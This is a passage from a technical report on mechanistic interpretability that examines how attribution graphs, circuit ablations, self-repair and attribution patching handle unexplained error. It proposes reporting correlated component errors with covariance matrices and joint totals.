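| "DAG" feature, 35 other inputs and six errors | 11% | 12% | 15% |

The choice of method matters much less for the real feature than in the invented cases. The feature's net input is 0.58 of the absolute total, mostly because of the single large negative edge. This is only one node, and the choice could matter more for nodes with stronger inhibition.

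The understatement comes from the denominator, which includes contributions that cancel. Taking absolute values never makes the errors look smaller, because the absolute sum is the most they could contribute if they all pushed in the same direction. A sum of variances has a different problem, its missing cross terms, but both calculations discard the information about which contributions reinforce each other.

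The denominator also depends on how finely the transcoder divides the explained part. If a node receives +1 from a feature and +1 from an error, the errors' share is 50%. If another transcoder represents the same feature contribution as two features of +3 and -2, the share falls to 17%, although nothing more has been explained. The errors' total isn't inflated in this way, because each error node contains a whole vector and opposing contributions within it cancel before the absolute value is taken.

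Cancellation between paths is also lost. If a feature raises the output by 3 through one path and lowers it by 3 through another, it has no net effect, but both paths add to its influence.

The signs of the larger edges seem reliable enough to use. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested edges between features in a Qwen model by adding a small vector along the source feature's direction and measuring the change in the target's input. Across 36,000 tests on 300 conversations, the predicted sign of the change was almost always right, and it was right in at least 95% of the tests on each graph. But the tests covered only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, and the predicted sizes of the changes became less accurate in longer conversations.

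A net share can also be misleading, because the net input can be close to zero. If features contribute +10 and -10.5 and an error contributes +1, the net input is 0.5 and the error's share is 200%. It would be clearer to report four numbers for an important node: the positive and negative totals from features and embeddings, and the positive and negative totals from errors.

### Pruning the graph

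Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total influence. They then recalculate the influences and keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.

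The table shows their results for another acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

At the default setting, completeness is 0.17 lower than at the 95% setting, and the graph has less than a quarter as many nodes. The smaller graph may be worth the lower completeness for someone who has to read it. The errors' 30% share then combines what the transcoder failed to reconstruct with what the researchers chose to leave out, and a single score can't separate the two.

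Pruning also ranks nodes by unsigned influence, so it can remove many small contributions with the same sign. Suppose a node receives +40 and -40 from two features and +1 from each of twenty others. Keeping only the two large inputs preserves 80% of the absolute total but none of the net input of +20, which comes entirely from the small ones.

### Errors that share a cause

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere" and warn that they sometimes hide the whole mechanism. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

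A transcoder's error has causes, since it depends on the activations from which the MLP block computes its output. The same missing feature could cause errors at several layers, or an early error could change the activations that produce a later one. The graph shows neither connection. All six errors that feed the "DAG" feature come from the final token, at layers 10 to 15, and four are positive. The graph would look the same whether these were six separate failures or one failure repeated across consecutive layers.

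The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* offers a hypothesis for how errors at different layers could share a cause. Several layers might compute a feature together, so that no single layer contains it in a form an SAE can detect. The partial results would then end up in those layers' errors.

One prompt gives only one value for each error, so it can't reveal a correlation. A researcher could run many prompts, record the signed contribution of each layer's error to the same output, and calculate the covariances. The same data could show whether the errors usually reinforce each other or only did so on the "DAG" prompt by coincidence.

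The missing edges can also make the unexplained part look too large. If a known feature causes part of an error, that part has an interpretable origin, but the replacement score counts the whole path as unexplained.

### How much the scores can support

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in transcoders and to find prompts on which the method works badly, not as quantities to maximize. This is reasonable, since a graph with a replacement score of 0.2 probably deserves less trust than one with 0.8. Hanna and colleagues similarly warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

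Ablation experiments also provide some evidence that influence measures something real. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted how much ablating it changed the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the ablation effect. These results support using influence to rank individual features by the size of their effects, but they don't show whether the unsigned influences of all the errors add up to the right share.

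Comparing transcoders is safest when their graphs have similar amounts of cancellation and similar path lengths. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to produce shorter paths than per-layer ones, and critics question whether those shorter paths reflect the model's actual computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post, tests this with a small two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer combines the results.

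A cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly, but it had no active features at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. With no errors, an attribution graph would have perfect completeness and replacement scores while omitting a step that the network performs. Ameisen and colleagues had warned that even perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the network.

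The post attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which scales a cross-layer feature's penalty with the length of its concatenated output vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. This encourages the transcoder to use early features for computation that belongs to later layers. In GPT-2 small, the post's cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had a fairly even spread. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the positive contributions to the top prediction in cross-layer graphs, while all layers contributed about equally in per-layer graphs.

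The two methods can also lead to different explanations of the same behavior. When Gemma 2 2B predicted the word "sell" in the text of the MIT software license, the per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and in an invented license it shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features, and based on that graph the model appeared to have simply memorized the text.

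The toy network convincingly shows that a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. The evidence from language models is weaker because nobody knows the true mechanism, and according to the post, the cross-layer account of the license could be correct. The toy network is also unusually easy to replace with a lookup table, since it has only 16 possible inputs. One proposed remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

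Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests on the 18-layer model don't clearly favor cross-layer or per-layer transcoders. The effects of perturbations in the original and local replacement models agreed in direction about equally well for both. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest versions their errors grew slightly faster after that.

If a cross-layer transcoder skips a step the model actually performs, the path gets shorter, and at the same completeness a shorter path raises the replacement score. Part of the advantage cross-layer transcoders have on that score could therefore come from leaving steps out.

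The scores also don't cover anything that the local replacement model holds fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified the correct option. That information was in the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph, so their omission doesn't count as error in either score. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduces a way to break down attention.

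## Removing components one at a time and together

An attribution graph traces contributions through an intact model. Researchers usually test whether a component matters by removing it and seeing how the output changes. The effects of removing several components separately can add up to much more, or much less, than the effect of removing them together.

This matters most in the study of circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that researchers think perform particular tasks. The components are often attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a coin to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once.

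To judge a circuit, researchers keep its components and ablate everything else. Zero ablation sets the omitted outputs to zero, mean ablation replaces them with their averages over other prompts, and resample ablation uses their values on one other prompt. A common score, in the form used by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, is

$$F=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}}-m_{\text{empty}}}$$

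where $m$ is the average margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor, and "empty" means that everything is ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average margin as the model.

The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that the two tests can identify different components as important. A set of heads may be enough to produce a behavior, yet removing it may do little damage because backup components elsewhere take over.

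### Single and joint effects

Let $D(A)$ be the drop in the margin when component $A$ is missing, and $D(A,B)$ the drop when $A$ and $B$ are both missing. The interaction between them is

$$I(A,B)=D(A,B)-D(A)-D(B)$$

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures this for pairs of one attention head and one MLP block and divides its absolute value by $|D(A)|+|D(B)|$ to get a relative figure.

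Suppose two interchangeable heads can each copy the right name to the output. Removing either one costs 0.3 logits, because the other makes up for most of the loss. Removing both costs 4 logits. The separate effects add up to 0.6, so the interaction is 3.4, or 85% of the joint effect. In terms of odds, the sum predicts that the right name becomes 1.8 times less likely relative to the wrong one, when it actually becomes 55 times less likely. A researcher who discards every component with an effect below 0.5 logits would discard both heads. (Dividing the 4 logits between the heads requires a further convention.)

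GPT-2 small has a real group of heads like this. On IOI, its "name mover" heads copy the right name, and "backup" heads do the same when the name movers are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing only the primary name movers lowered the margin by about 0.28, from 2.57. Removing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, while the effects of removing each head separately add up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect, so the discrepancy is specific to this group.

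A chain has the opposite problem. Suppose one head finds the repeated name, a second passes that information on, and a third uses it to choose the answer. Removing any one of them breaks the chain and lowers the score by 4 logits. Removing all three also lowers it by only 4, but the separate effects add up to 12, so the heads seem to account for 300% of the effect, 100% each.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles. Removing two of its first-layer heads separately gave effects that sum to 2.244, but removing both together gave an effect of 0.732. At least one head must have an effect of 1.122 or more by itself, so removing the other as well repairs some of the damage, which couldn't happen if the heads formed a simple chain. The paper calls this redundancy, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the same word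 for backup heads, where the joint effect is larger than the sum, so the sign of the interaction is more informative than the label.

### Interaction is not covariance

Interaction means that the effect of one component depends on whether another is present. It can be measured on a single prompt. Covariance means that two quantities vary together across prompts, so it takes many prompts to measure. On any one prompt, the joint effect is $a+b+i$, where $a$ and $b$ are the separate effects and $i$ is the interaction. Over many prompts,

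$$\mathbb{E}[\text{joint}]=\mathbb{E}[a]+\mathbb{E}[b]+\mathbb{E}[i]$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{joint})=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(i)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,i)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(b,i)$$

Interactions between components and correlated errors can each occur without the other. Suppose that, on every prompt, removing either of the two interchangeable heads alone lowers the output by exactly 0.3 logits and removing both lowers it by 4. Every covariance across prompts is then zero, but the separate effects add up to only 0.6 logits, which is 3.4 too low.

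Now suppose two heads don't interact. On half the prompts, removing either head lowers the logit by 2, and on the other half, removing them has no effect. Adding the two average effects of 1 correctly predicts the average joint effect of 2. But the variance of the joint effect is 4, while the two separate variances add up to only 2, because their sum omits the cross term, which is also 2.

Predicting the average effect of removing components together requires the interaction between them, and predicting the spread of that effect also requires the covariances. A table of average single effects includes neither. The same two problems, nonlinear compounding and correlated errors, arose when researchers replaced several layers with transcoders.

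### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurements of compensation between components in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays. They compared two effects of removing a layer. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit if every other layer's output stays the same. The total effect also includes how later layers respond.

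For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a missing layer could disrupt those after it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. At middle layers, it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

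Backup layers were only part of the cause. Some late MLP blocks normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, and they reduced it less when an earlier layer had stopped promoting that token. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLP blocks. The direct effect there predicted 92% of the variance in the compensation, which measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the logit it restored. The compensation occurred even though DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that backup heads result from dropout.

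McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two mechanisms with a toy model that also separates interaction from covariance. The output is $y=x+f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In the erasure version, $f=-x$. In the self-repair version, $f=0$ when $x=u$ and $f=u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both versions. In the erasure version, $x$ and $f$ normally have a correlation of -1, so a researcher could notice the connection without removing anything. In the self-repair version, $f$ is normally always zero, so its covariance with $x$ is also zero and a researcher can find the backup only through ablation.

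Something like erasure is common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighboring layers write partly opposing vectors to the residual stream in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. If two vectors with that similarity have equal lengths, the squared length of their sum is 20% less than the sum of their squared lengths. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The correction therefore depends on the earlier layer's contribution, and removing that contribution would also remove much of the correction.

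*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the evidence to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but its size varied greatly between tokens. Later components sometimes barely compensated and sometimes overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

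Possibly 30% of this self-repair comes from the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Let $S$ be that divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. With later layers held fixed, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term is +0.20 and the second is -0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has repaired almost 40% of the damage.

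Rushing and Nanda suggest that the divisor shrinks because components' outputs are often correlated. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, removing it reduces the stream's norm considerably. The smaller divisor then amplifies every other component's contribution, so the correlation produces an interaction between components.

### Recurring errors in attribution patching

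Measuring even single effects takes a lot of computation. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value on another prompt and reruns the model, so it needs one run per component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run by multiplying each activation's change between the prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

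This straight-line estimate can miss important components. This can happen when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, where the gradient is almost zero even though a large change would have a large effect. It can also happen when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, its total effect is 0.5. Overestimating the 4.5 by 10% gives an estimate of 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

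Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied how such errors are distributed. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Many components' errors had the same sign on a single prompt, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task.

Totals are less reliable when errors share a sign across components or recur across prompts. If 1,000 components each have an error of 0.01, the error in their sum is typically about 0.3 when the signs are random, but 10 when they all agree. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove a recurring error.

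Recurring errors are also easier to correct. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and used the median error of a representative sample to adjust the neurons they hadn't measured. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI, the same approach increased the error by 52% in one of these models, probably because the calibration measurements overrepresented cases with large estimates.

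Correcting the single effects doesn't supply the interactions. If $g_i$ is the straight-line estimate for component $i$ and $G_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the output with respect to the changes in components $i$ and $j$, the joint effect of changing all the components is, to second order,

$$\text{joint effect}\approx\sum_i g_i+\tfrac12\sum_i G_{ii}+\sum_{i<j}G_{ij}$$

Measuring each component exactly gives the first two sums. The third contains the interactions, which appear only when at least two components change together. Zhang, Zheng and Wang likewise warn that a circuit may not be faithful when everything outside it is ablated, even if the effects of individual components are accurate.

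### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A joint ablation includes all the interactions, but an average over prompts can still hide where a circuit fails. Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared circuits with GPT-2 small on IOI, separating the prompts that the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. They tested a hand-built circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. EAP-IG ranks connections by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. All three methods are designed to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts it gets wrong.

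The model made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, overall agreement is the weighted average

$$A=(1-\varepsilon)\,A_{\text{correct}}+\varepsilon\,A_{\text{error}}$$

The first two columns below give their results with mean ablation. The last column, which applies the formula with $\varepsilon=0.884\%$, and the bottom row were calculated for this report.

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Overall |
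|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always gives the right name | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The handmade circuit has a faithfulness score $F$ of 0.956 and an overall agreement of almost 99%, but it reproduces only about one in seven of the model's mistakes. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces nearly three times as many but has a lower overall score. A rule that always gives the right name scores higher than all four circuits, although it contains no information about how GPT-2 works.

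Overall agreement is high because the unexplained cases coincide with rare failures. For the handmade circuit, 60% of all disagreements fall on the 0.9% of prompts that the model gets wrong. The correlation between disagreement and model error, each scored 1 or 0 per prompt, is about 0.71. The circuit is therefore least useful for understanding the model's failures. When errors are common, poor agreement on them lowers the average more. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong 40% of the time, and a small circuit matched 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. Overall agreement was about 70%, low enough to make clear that the explanation is incomplete.

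Errors often have small margins, so a small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore also compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. On IOI the gap remained. The handmade circuit matched 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. But on some of the science questions the gap disappeared, so small margins explain part of the general pattern. The results also depend on the type of ablation. With resample ablation, the handmade circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. On another task, completing a program's documentation, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

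The errors that the handmade circuit failed to reproduce had identifiable causes. The researchers searched for heads to add to the circuit, each active only at certain positions in the sentence. In a test on 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose by about 0.1 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, agreement on errors reached at most 41.3%.

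Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence. In one prompt, Courtney "gave a bone to" someone, and the model wrongly answered Courtney instead of Sara. Replacing the object information in the added heads with information about a snack restored the right name for 107 of the 137 recovered errors. The handmade circuit did not include this influence, which rarely changes the answer but helps cause many of the mistakes.

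### Testing the worst combination

Removing everything outside a circuit tests only one combination. Bushnaq and colleagues designed the weight decomposition that they compared with transcoders to withstand many. It has 38,912 simple parts, called subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are in use. For each token, a second network gives every subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1, and about 205 have an importance above zero. During a test, each subcomponent is multiplied by

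$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from fully removed ($r=0$) to fully present ($r=1$). The output should stay nearly the same whatever the $r$ values are.

Removing different subsets of the unimportant components is a much stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one component raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test would pass them as unimportant, although removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3. The simpler test would also accept a lookup table with one invented component for each training text, since on any given text all the other components could be removed without changing the output. The stricter test would reject the table because leaving some of those other components in place would change the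 output.

No one can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues use both random and adversarial values of $r$. An optimizer finds the adversarial values by repeatedly adjusting them to increase the KL divergence from the original model. In the evaluation, it must use the same values for all 128 passages in a batch, so it can't exploit the peculiarities of a single text.

Random ablations raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversarial results depended on how long the optimizer searched:

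| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 320 steps the output is almost unrelated to the original model's, even though the optimizer could only weaken parts rated as less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition isn't as robust as they would like. The search can find a harmful combination but can't rule one out, because a better search might find something worse. The divergence at a given number of steps is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case.

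Requiring perfect robustness may be too strict, however. Imagine 10,000 inactive parts, half of which raise a logit by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing each with a probability of one half typically shifts the logit by about 0.5. An adversary that removes only the parts that lower the logit raises it by 50. Under random removal the small effects are uncorrelated and mostly cancel, but the adversary chooses removals whose effects all have the same sign. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call such parts important, since the model hardly uses them.

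They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform, such as removing the parts involved in biology to erase a model's knowledge of it. That combination is unlikely to match the noise on unrelated texts by chance, so if removing it changes the output on those texts, the decomposition probably has a systematic flaw.

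## How to report the unexplained part when its components are correlated

A list of separate errors doesn't contain enough information to calculate their combined size. The procedure proposed below is meant to supply the missing information. Each step is standard in measurement or statistics, but nobody appears to have applied all of them together to a neural network.

This section uses an invented example in which researchers replace three layers of a model with transcoders. Each transcoder's error changes the margin between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Across prompts, each change has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and every pair of changes has a correlation of 0.5. The margin has a variance of 30.

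### The proposed procedure

1. Choose one output, one collection of texts, and one way of replacing or removing components. For transcoders, state whether later ones read the original activations or altered ones.
2. Introduce all the errors in a single run and record how much the output changes on each prompt. The variance of that change is the joint total.
3. On the same prompts, introduce each error separately, record the signed changes, and calculate their covariance matrix.
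4. Report the sum of the variances, the cross terms and the joint total on separate lines.
5. Calculate error bars by resampling whole prompts or documents.

If error $i$ changes the output by $d_{pi}$ on prompt $p$, and $\bar d_i$ is its average over $n$ prompts, the covariance matrix and the total it predicts are

$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{p=1}^{n}(d_{pi}-\bar d_i)(d_{pj}-\bar d_j),\qquad \text{predicted total}=\sum_i C_{ii}+2\sum_{i<j}C_{ij}$$

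In the example, the matrix has 1 in each diagonal entry and 0.5 everywhere else, so the results would look like this:

| | Variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three variances | 3 | 10% |
| Cross terms | 3 | 10% |
| Predicted total | 6 | 20% |
| Joint total | 6 | 20% |

Dropping the cross terms would give 10%, half the true figure. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) also lists cross terms separately, in a formula for the covariance of a network's output. The formula has one term for uncertain inputs, one for uncertain weights, and two for the covariance between inputs and weights.

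The average change should be reported on its own line because the variance does not include it. If each of the three errors also lowered the margin by 0.5 on average, together they would lower it by an average of 1.5, and the mean squared change would be 6 + 1.5² = 8.25.

The predicted and joint totals agree here because the errors add. As with replaced layers, a gap between them would suggest nonlinear compounding. Compounding can involve three or more components at once, and then no test of pairs detects it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a label that depends on whether the number of ones among three random bits is odd. Any two of the bits give no information about the label, but all three determine it. Some standard interaction scores are zero for every pair of bits, while others assign each pair a value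 that belongs to all three together.

One method separates each component's unique, redundant and synergistic effects, but the full calculation requires measuring every combination of components. Three components have 8 combinations, and 17 have 131,072. Comparing the predicted total with the joint total takes far less work and can show that such interactions exist, but not which components cause them.

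### Cost, and whether the split is needed

The joint total comes first because it answers the main question and needs only two runs per prompt, one with the original model and one with all the errors. Measuring the separate effects takes one more run per component. If that takes too much compute, attribution patching can estimate them all with a single backward pass. Its estimates can be badly wrong, but a large gap between the total they predict and the joint total would be a sign of this.

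The joint total is enough for someone who only wants to know how much is unexplained on these texts. Similarly, van der Veen and colleagues say that a laboratory that carries out every stage of a measurement itself can combine the stages into one calculation and needn't report the covariances between them, but must report them if someone else will do the next stage. They recommend publishing everything others need to reproduce a result, including the covariance matrix where it matters.

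Readers can learn things from the matrix that they can't learn from the joint total. For example, the first two errors have a combined variance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so perfecting the third transcoder would halve the unexplained part. The matrix also distinguishes a small total made of small errors from one made of large errors that cancel. The second kind is more fragile because the errors may stop cancelling on other texts. Sharkey and colleagues explain that when a test refutes an explanation, researchers have to improve either the decomposition or their hypotheses about its parts. To do either, they need some idea of which parts are failing.

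### The choice of inputs

Error covariances depend on the texts used to measure them. Suppose half the prompts are prose, where the three errors have a correlation of 0.2, and half are computer code, where they have a correlation of 0.8. Each error has a variance of 1 in both halves. The variance of their sum is then 4.2 for prose and 7.8 for code. If the margin has a variance of 30 in each half, the unexplained share is 20% overall, but 14% for prose and 26% for code.

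Mixing different kinds of text can also create a correlation. Suppose the errors are independent within prose and within code, with a variance of 0.5 each, but average about +0.7 on code and -0.7 on prose. Over the whole collection, each error has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, as in the main example. The 20% is still correct for the mixture, but subtracting the average error for each kind of text would leave a combined variance of only 1.5. Researchers should therefore report results for each major kind of text as well as for the whole collection.

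The total also depends on the values used to replace missing components. Aghilar and colleagues draw these values from a background distribution, and they stress that this distribution defines the quantity being measured. Mean ablation and resample ablation can therefore give different totals without either being wrong.

### Noisy covariances

With 36 components there are 630 covariances to estimate, and many of the estimates will be inaccurate. The total is still as easy to estimate as the variance of a single quantity, because the entries of the estimated covariance matrix sum to exactly the variance of the summed changes.

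With 100 independent prompts and normally distributed errors, the standard uncertainties in the three-error example would be about 0.3 for the sum of the variances, 0.6 for the cross terms and 0.85 for the total. Combining the first two in quadrature gives only 0.65 because the two estimates are positively correlated, so the uncertainty of the total has to be estimated directly from the total.

Setting every statistically insignificant covariance to zero would be a mistake. Suppose the 36 components have equal variances and true correlations of 0.05. With 100 prompts, each estimated correlation has a standard uncertainty of about 0.1, so most of them would fail a significance test. Setting those covariances to zero would remove most of the cross-term total, even though the cross terms together nearly triple the combined variance.

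A researcher can compute the error bars by bootstrapping. With 200 documents, this means drawing 200 at random with replacement, recalculating every line of the table, and repeating the process about a thousand times. The spread of each line's values estimates its uncertainty. The output's variance should also be recalculated each time, because its error may be correlated with the error in the unexplained part.

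Drawing single tokens would make the error bars too small because squared errors within a document are correlated. Benchmark questions about one passage need clustered standard errors for the same reason. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the correlation is only 0.01, Kish's formula gives a design effect of about 11. The 200,000 tokens then give about as much information as 18,000 independent ones, and error bars that assume independence would be too small by a factor of 3.3.

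### When no covariance is available

Published results often contain only the size of each error, perhaps measured on different texts. The combined size then has an upper limit, which follows from the fact that a variance can't be negative. For two errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1}{\sigma_1}-\frac{e_2}{\sigma_2}\right)=1+1-2r\ge 0$$

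so $r$ is at most 1 and the covariance is at most $\sigma_1\sigma_2$. Putting this largest possible value into every cross term gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)\le\sum_i\sigma_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)^2$$

For the three errors, the upper limit is (1 + 1 + 1)² = 9, or 30% of the output's variance. The lower limit is zero, because three errors with equal variances and pairwise correlations of -0.5 cancel completely. Complete cancellation is possible unless one standard deviation is larger than the sum of the others. With standard deviations of 5, 1 and 1, the combined standard deviation is between 3 and 7, so the variance is between 9 and 49.

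Without any information about the correlations, a report on the example should therefore give the unexplained part as "between 0% and 30%". We have no reason to think that the 10% from simple addition is the most likely value. If we have good reason to think that no correlation is negative, the range narrows to between 10% and 30%. This assumption is easier to defend for two weights calibrated against the same standard than for transcoders. Transcoders that miss the same feature would tend to have positively correlated errors, but joint training can produce errors that cancel.

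Knowing only some of the correlations still narrows the range. If someone has measured the correlation between the first two errors and it gives their sum a variance of 3, the standard deviation of that sum is 1.73. Adding the third error, with a standard deviation of 1, gives a combined standard deviation between 0.73 and 2.73, and an unexplained share between 2% and 25%. The upper limit is below 30% because the third error can't be perfectly correlated with both of the others when they aren't perfectly correlated with each other.

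A joint total determines the sum of the cross terms even without a covariance matrix. The same reasoning gave a rough estimate of the correlation for the transcoders in the four-layer model. This reasoning works only if the errors add linearly and all the measurements use the same kind of text.

The limit quickly becomes useless as the number of components grows. If each of 17 layers contributes an error of 1%, the simple sum is 17% and the limit is 17 times as large, or 289%. Only a joint measurement or an estimate of the covariances would then reveal much about the total.

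### Dividing the shared part

People will still want to know how much of the 6 units of variance belongs to each error. There are several defensible answers:

| Method | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cross terms unassigned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Predict the total, using the errors in order | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Add the errors in order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
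| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every row sums to 6. The second row comes from adding the errors one at a time to a linear regression that predicts the total, and crediting each error with the resulting increase in predicted variance. With error 1 alone, the best prediction is twice that error, which has a variance of 4. Adding error 2 raises the predicted variance to 5.33, and adding error 3 raises it to 6. Reversing the order would cut the share of error 1 from 4 units to 0.67, or from 13% of the output's variance to 2%, while the total would stay at 20%.

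The third row also uses an order, but it starts without errors, introduces them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting increase in variance. Error 1 adds 1, error 2 adds its own variance and one cross term, and error 3 adds its own variance and two cross terms. The last error gets the largest share here, whereas the first one does in the second row. A paper that reports shares "in layer order" therefore has to explain which calculation it used.

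Each error alone predicts 4 of the 6 units, so adding these figures would give 12. This is the same double counting that occurred with overlapping predictors of SAE error.

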